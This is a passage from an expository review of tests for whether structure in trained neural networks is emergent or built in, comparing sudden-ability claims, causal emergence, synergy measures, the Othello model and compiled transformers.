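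The two explanations are not equally testable. Researchers can prove that a mechanism is simpler than it seemed by finding a better vocabulary for it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the mechanism is complex, because there is no general way to calculate a useful lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A short description may also exist that nobody can find. ARC points out that most cryptographers believe in a form of obfuscation that can rewrite any program so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs show. The rewritten program would still have a short description, consisting of the original program, the obfuscation method and a random seed.

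Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like this. If it did, the network would be simple for an observer with unlimited time and complex for everyone else, and studying the finished weights would not help. ARC therefore wants to follow the training process and record each piece of structure when it first appears in the weights.

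## Emergent or built in: the proposed tests

Even a complete account of a network's mechanism might not show whether the mechanism emerged or somebody built it in. Researchers disagree about how to tell, mainly because they mean different things by "emergent". McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, uses a very broad definition, under which a property of a whole is emergent if the individual parts lack it. Gold is shiny, for example, although a gold atom isn't. A pocket calculator's ability to add is also emergent by this standard, because no single transistor can add, even though engineers planned every step. McKenzie also reviews narrower signs of emergence, including unpredictability, irreducibility and self-organisation, and notes that nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient.

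Four cases show how the stricter tests differ. The first is the calculator, and the second is a compiled transformer, whose weights a compiler produced from a hand-written program. The third is the Othello model, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game. The fourth is the glider, a pattern of five live cells in Conway's Game of Life that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

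### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 such abilities. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci describe a well-known case, adding three-digit numbers. Accuracy was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion.

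Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises with model size from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. A score that gives credit for each token shows steady progress.

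Berti and colleagues find parts of this reply unconvincing. They object that the score Schaeffer and colleagues preferred for arithmetic counts wrong tokens, so for 4237 + 5487 the answer 2724 scores nearly as well as the correct 9724. They also object to the threshold for calling a result emergent, which required the range of scores across model sizes to be more than 100 times the median step. They would accept a ratio of 20 or more. But their own example of a jump, with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, has a ratio of only 8.5, so it would fail their threshold too.

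Later results conflict. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues still found jumps with continuous scores, while Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size with different random seeds. Near the critical size, the runs fell into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, although the change looked abrupt in a single series of models.

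Such a curve records only behaviour, whether it is smooth or abrupt. A program missing its final loop also fails until someone adds it, but Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the resulting jump in performance isn't an emergent property.

### A simpler description inside the system

Krakauer and colleagues take their own criterion from physics. Engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk properties such as mass and pressure without knowing where any molecule is. These coarse-grained variables screen off the molecules, meaning that the molecular details add nothing useful once the variables are known. In a network, the corresponding evidence would be a small set of internal variables that explain and predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations.

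For the glider, such a description is much shorter than a list of cells. Listing every cell of a 100 × 100 board takes 10,000 bits. If the board contains only a glider, its position takes 13.3 bits and its shape and heading take another 4, and these roughly 17 bits are enough to predict every later state.

According to Krakauer and colleagues, the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

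1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a short description.
2. Criticality: the organisation changes rapidly or abruptly as a control variable, such as temperature, changes.
3. Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
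5. Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help to solve different ones.

They reject some popular candidates on these grounds. One is double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, because simple linear regression can show the same pattern. They find a result by Guth and Ménard more persuasive because it also includes evidence of an internal reorganisation. In an image network, the peak of the double-descent curve coincided with a change in the statistical structure of the weights.

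Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and fluids, complex structure arises from simple parts that follow simple rules. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, extract structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each weight of a language model individually, so organised behaviour is expected, and a claim of emergence needs evidence from inside the network.

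A calculator has to screen off detail as much as any natural system does, because its results must not depend on the exact voltage in each transistor. Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless call its functions engineered, since designers aimed at them. They contrast it with quartz, which generates a voltage under pressure although nobody designed, trained or selected it to do so. They also argue that if extensive training "programs" a global property into a learning system, that property is hardly emergent.

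This adds a requirement about history to one about structure, and a property can meet one without meeting the other. Krakauer and colleagues themselves list flocking birds and the receptive fields of visual neurons as examples of knowledge-in emergence, although evolution or learning produced both. So a property can't be disqualified just because optimisation produced it.

### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel's theory leaves history out and looks for the levels of description at which a system's causes and effects are most tightly linked. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts from a table of the probabilities of moving from each of a system's n states to each other state. Let C be the current state, set to each of the n states equally often, and let E be the state that follows. Then

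determinism = 1 − H(E | C)/log₂ n and specificity = H(E)/log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor. Specificity is 1 if all states are equally common as successors. The combined score is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1,

where CP stands for "causal primitives". It ranges from 0 to 1.

Merging some of the states gives a coarser system with its own table and CP. If CP rises, the coarser level is causally emergent. Hoel follows a path of successive mergers and records the gain in CP at each step. Dividing each gain by the total gives a share pᵢ, and the emergent complexity is the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This entropy is zero if one level supplies the whole gain, and highest if all levels contribute equally.

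In an example system with four states, states 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 3 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability.

| Level | Determinism | Specificity | CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | – |
| (1, 2), 3, 4 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The gains make up 16 and 84 per cent of the total, so the emergent complexity is 0.63 bits. Two equal gains would give 1 bit. If states 3 and 4 never changed, merging 1 and 2 would raise CP from 0.75 to 1 in a single step, and the emergent complexity would be zero. A badly chosen merger lowers CP, as when merging 1 and 3 in the original system reduces it from 0.5 to 0.21. Hoel also compares two eight-state systems. One gains mostly at the coarsest level and has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits, while the other has structure at intermediate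 levels and reaches 2.07 bits.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) compares every possible grouping with all the finer ones below it, instead of following a single path. In the four-state example, only four of the 14 groupings with at least two groups contribute: the original states, the merger of either natural pair, and the merger of both. The paper also shows that emergence in Hoel's sense can be built in, by designing a system in which one chosen coarse level supplies all of it. Jansma and Hoel arrange the system's states in cycles, and at each step the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is.

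In the four-state example, merging both pairs doubles CP, but the current state carries one bit of information about the next state before and after. CP rises only because the formula divides this bit by log₂ n, which falls from 2 to 1. Hoel regards such cases as real macroscale causation that the 2013 version of his theory missed because it used the undivided figure, but a sceptic could equally call the merger a good compression.

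*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports a similar objection to the earlier version, that it provides a causal explanation but no new causal powers. Others object to treating all states as equally likely. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) concedes Scott Aaronson's point that, if states are weighted by how often they occur, the average information is no higher at the coarser level. Hoel replies that CP can rise even with those weights.

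The theory is difficult to apply to a trained network in practice. Jansma and Hoel analysed systems with at most 40 states, whereas ten on-off units already have 1,024. Researchers also have to choose the finest level of description. If that level consists of noisy voltages, describing a calculator in terms of digits can produce a large gain. If it consists of exact numbers, there is no noise to remove, so gains can come only from states that lead to the same next state.

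### Synergy

Fernando Rosas and others look for information that parts carry together but not separately. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two parts carry about a target into four components:

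I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

If X₁, X₂ and Y are copies of one random bit, X₁ and X₂ carry redundant information about Y. If X₁ and X₂ are independent random bits and Y is their XOR, neither alone reveals anything about Y, but together they determine it, so the information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

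Addition modulo 113 shows why the choice of parts matters. When the inputs are random, knowing one gives no information about the answer, and knowing both gives all 6.82 bits. If the inputs count as the parts, a trained network, a calculator and a printed table of sums therefore all have the same synergy. Measuring synergy can tell us about the network itself only if the parts are internal components, such as attention heads.

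Mutual information alone doesn't determine all four components, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). With six or more parts, the full decomposition is intractable, and researchers often use a shortcut instead. For a feature V of the whole system and parts X_k,

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+ℓ}).

Ψ is a measure of how well V predicts its own value ℓ steps later, minus the sum of how well each part alone predicts that value. A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence in this sense, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum counts shared information once for every part that has it.

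For example, suppose each of ten parts has a copy of one shared bit that never changes and a random bit of its own that does. The random bits change in such a way that the number of 1s among them stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. Let V be the shared bit together with this odd-or-even value. V predicts its own future perfectly, which is 2 bits. Each part predicts 1 of those bits, the shared one, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back the information that Ψ subtracts more than once. Here the correction is 9 bits, because Ψ subtracts the shared bit ten times instead of once. The result is 1 bit, the odd-or-even value, which no single part reveals.

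Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of the decomposition to Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. While each model wrote a 100-token answer, they recorded the size of every attention head's output at each token. For the DeepSeek model, they used larger modules called experts instead of heads. They calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and ranked the heads by the difference between the two. Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was missing at the start of training and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

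They also added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, which lowered accuracy on mathematics problems much more than adding it to redundant or random heads. In another experiment, they fine-tuned only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, training the synergistic half gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half, over five runs each. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

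The ranking is relative, so every model has a most synergistic quarter of heads, even if there is little synergy in total. It is also based only on pairs of heads and the size of their outputs. The interventions show that these heads matter for mathematics, but middle layers could matter for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers would be a better control. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a different measure and finds only redundancy among groups of three heads in early layers, which agrees with the ranking.

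Riedl and Rosas describe a test on groups of ten language-model agents. The agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ψ was above zero. The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted a group's success, but neither did so alone. Riedl and Rosas also conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify which parts, target, timescale or definition of redundancy to use.

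### Structure that the generating program lacks

Finzi and colleagues compare what a network learns with the program that produced its data. Their epiplexity experiments suggest that observers with limited computation can learn methods that the program never uses. In the Game of Life, a catalogue of gliders and their collisions would be structure of this kind, since the rule doesn't contain them. Unlike causal emergence and synergy, this comparison directly addresses where the structure came from.

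### The Othello model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start, leaving 60 to play. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer on about 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, each written as a list of the squares played. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that the network was never given the rules or the state of the board, although the rules and moves together determine that state exactly.

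The trained network's preferred next move was almost always legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network could either exploit superficial statistics of move lists or keep track of the board. To find out which it did, Li and colleagues trained probes, small auxiliary networks that predict the state of each square from the transformer's activations. The probes were wrong for 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when the transformer had random weights.

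Simple linear probes did much worse at first. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found that they work well if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. The network represented the board in a simple form, but not in the terms the researchers first tried.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59), which memorised games could hardly explain.

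Krakauer and colleagues consider the Othello model a possible example of emergence through compression. Many different lists of moves lead to the same board. Recording the board takes about 101 bits, since it has at most 3⁶⁴ configurations, while a list of the first 40 moves can take up to 211 bits. But Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that the model's board representation causes it to predict legal moves. That seems too harsh given the interventions, although these don't show that the whole prediction depends on the board representation.

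Their other reservation is better founded. The post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the network works out the board using many local rules rather than one general procedure. Each rule covers a few squares and a particular pattern. For example, a rule might mark one square as flipped if a disc has just appeared on a certain other square and the squares between them are occupied. So although the representation of the board is compact, the method for calculating it may be long.

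*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to describe when each neuron is active. Many neurons follow short logical rules that fit the game, and intervening on them changes the network's behaviour in predictable ways. Other parts of the computation are more distributed and don't reduce to such rules.

### Compiled transformers as a control

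The mechanism of a compiled transformer is built in because a person wrote it. In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, at every position in a text. The compiled network marks each x with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks. In Gao and colleagues' network, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal in much the same way, but training produced that step.

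Researchers have used compiled transformers mainly to check circuit-finding methods, since they know the correct circuit in advance. For description length, a close counterpart is the hand-built network for addition modulo 113, which takes about 2,300 bits to describe in Chatterjee and Sudijono's code. Nobody appears to have calculated causal emergence, synergy or epiplexity for a compiled transformer.

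Part of the tests' outcome is predictable. A compiled network for XOR must show a full bit of synergy between its inputs, because the function requires it. More generally, if someone typed a trained network's final weights into a second machine by hand, every measure that uses only weights, activations or outputs would give both machines the same score. Such measures therefore cannot distinguish emergent from built-in complexity without evidence of how the network came about. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues supply some of this evidence by comparing stages of training, and untrained networks provide a baseline for how much complexity comes from the architecture.

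### Where the verdicts differ

The test of sudden improvement cannot classify the four cases, because it applies to families of models of different sizes. The other tests give conflicting results for most of the cases.

| | Calculator | Compiled transformer | Othello model | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler internal description, not designed | no, designed | no, designed | possible, but the method may not be simple | yes |
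| Causal emergence | likely if the finest level is noisy | possible, not calculated | possible, not calculated | depends on which boards count |
| Synergy | yes, between inputs | yes for tasks like XOR | plausible, not calculated | depends on the estimate |
| Structure absent from the program | no | no | local rules perhaps, board no | yes |

For the glider, the definitions leave important choices open, such as which boards count as states. Suppose a board of 100 × 100 cells, with opposite edges joined, contains one glider of known shape and heading, and we look only at every fourth step. Each of the 10,000 positions leads to exactly one other position, and no two share a successor. CP is already 1, so merging states cannot raise it. If all possible boards count as states, merging could raise CP, because many boards share a successor. An empty board and a board with one live cell, for example,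 both lead to an empty board.

Two estimates of synergy have opposite signs for the same glider. The glider's position predicts its next position perfectly, which is 13.3 bits. A single cell supplies only 0.0062 bits, but the total over 10,000 cells is 62, and subtracting it makes Ψ about −49. The correction of Sas and colleagues, with the common definition of redundancy, adds back nearly all of the 62 bits, which raises Ψ to about +13. That definition can overstate redundancy, so the corrected figure may be too high.

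In the Othello model, the tests of Krakauer and colleagues and of Finzi and colleagues favour different parts of the network. Krakauer and colleagues are interested in the board representation and regard the local rules as a reason for doubt. But a program that generates legal games has to track the board itself, so the network's board representation recovers structure that was already in the source, although the data left it out. The source does not contain the local rules, so on the approach of Finzi and colleagues they are the better candidate for new structure. The network may need these rules because it has only eight layers, and updating the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps.

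### Design, data and the demand for simplicity

Trained networks are designed to varying degrees. The programmer of a compiled transformer specifies both the behaviour and the mechanism, whereas Nanda and colleagues specified only the behaviour of their modulo-113 network. Training data can also specify part of the mechanism, as the intermediate rows did for the looped networks of Finzi and colleagues. The Game of Life was also partly designed. Conway chose its rule after looking for one with interesting behaviour, but Richard Guy discovered the glider later.

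A trained network's behaviour can be built in while its mechanism is emergent, so having a training target is not enough to make the whole network "designed". Krakauer and colleagues' argument about targets is convincing for the behaviour, but it applies to the mechanism only to the extent that the target or the data prescribed the steps.

Another objection is that the complexity may come from the data. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because the beach is uneven, but the ant itself may follow simple rules. Similarly, a language model's output could be complex because human text is complex. Krakauer and colleagues argue similarly that the more information about the world language already contains, the weaker the case for emergence in a model that learned from it.

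One test is to train the same network on different data, like putting Simon's ant on different beaches. The requential codes of Qiu and colleagues differed greatly in length between kinds of training data, which means that much of the complexity depended on the data. The reverse test keeps the data fixed and changes the network or how it is trained. Sager and colleagues rescaled the training signal and obtained very different numbers of working units from the same sums, which can't be an effect of the data. The analogy is limited because the beach doesn't change the ant, whereas a network stores part of its data in its weights. The trained network is therefore itself complex, even if the complexity came from outside.

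The demand for a simple internal description may also be too strict, though at least one small network with a simple task can meet it. Berti and colleagues turn the demand into three questions: whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the weights add no information about the behaviour once the circuit is known. The modulo-113 network does well on all three when its five frequencies are taken as the circuit.

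For larger models, a negative answer is hard to interpret, because researchers may not have found the right variables. Linear probes for Othello had this problem until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed what the probes looked for. A large collection of rules might also count as emergent if nobody specified the rules and they work together. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have begun to supply internal evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues list have not been tested this way.
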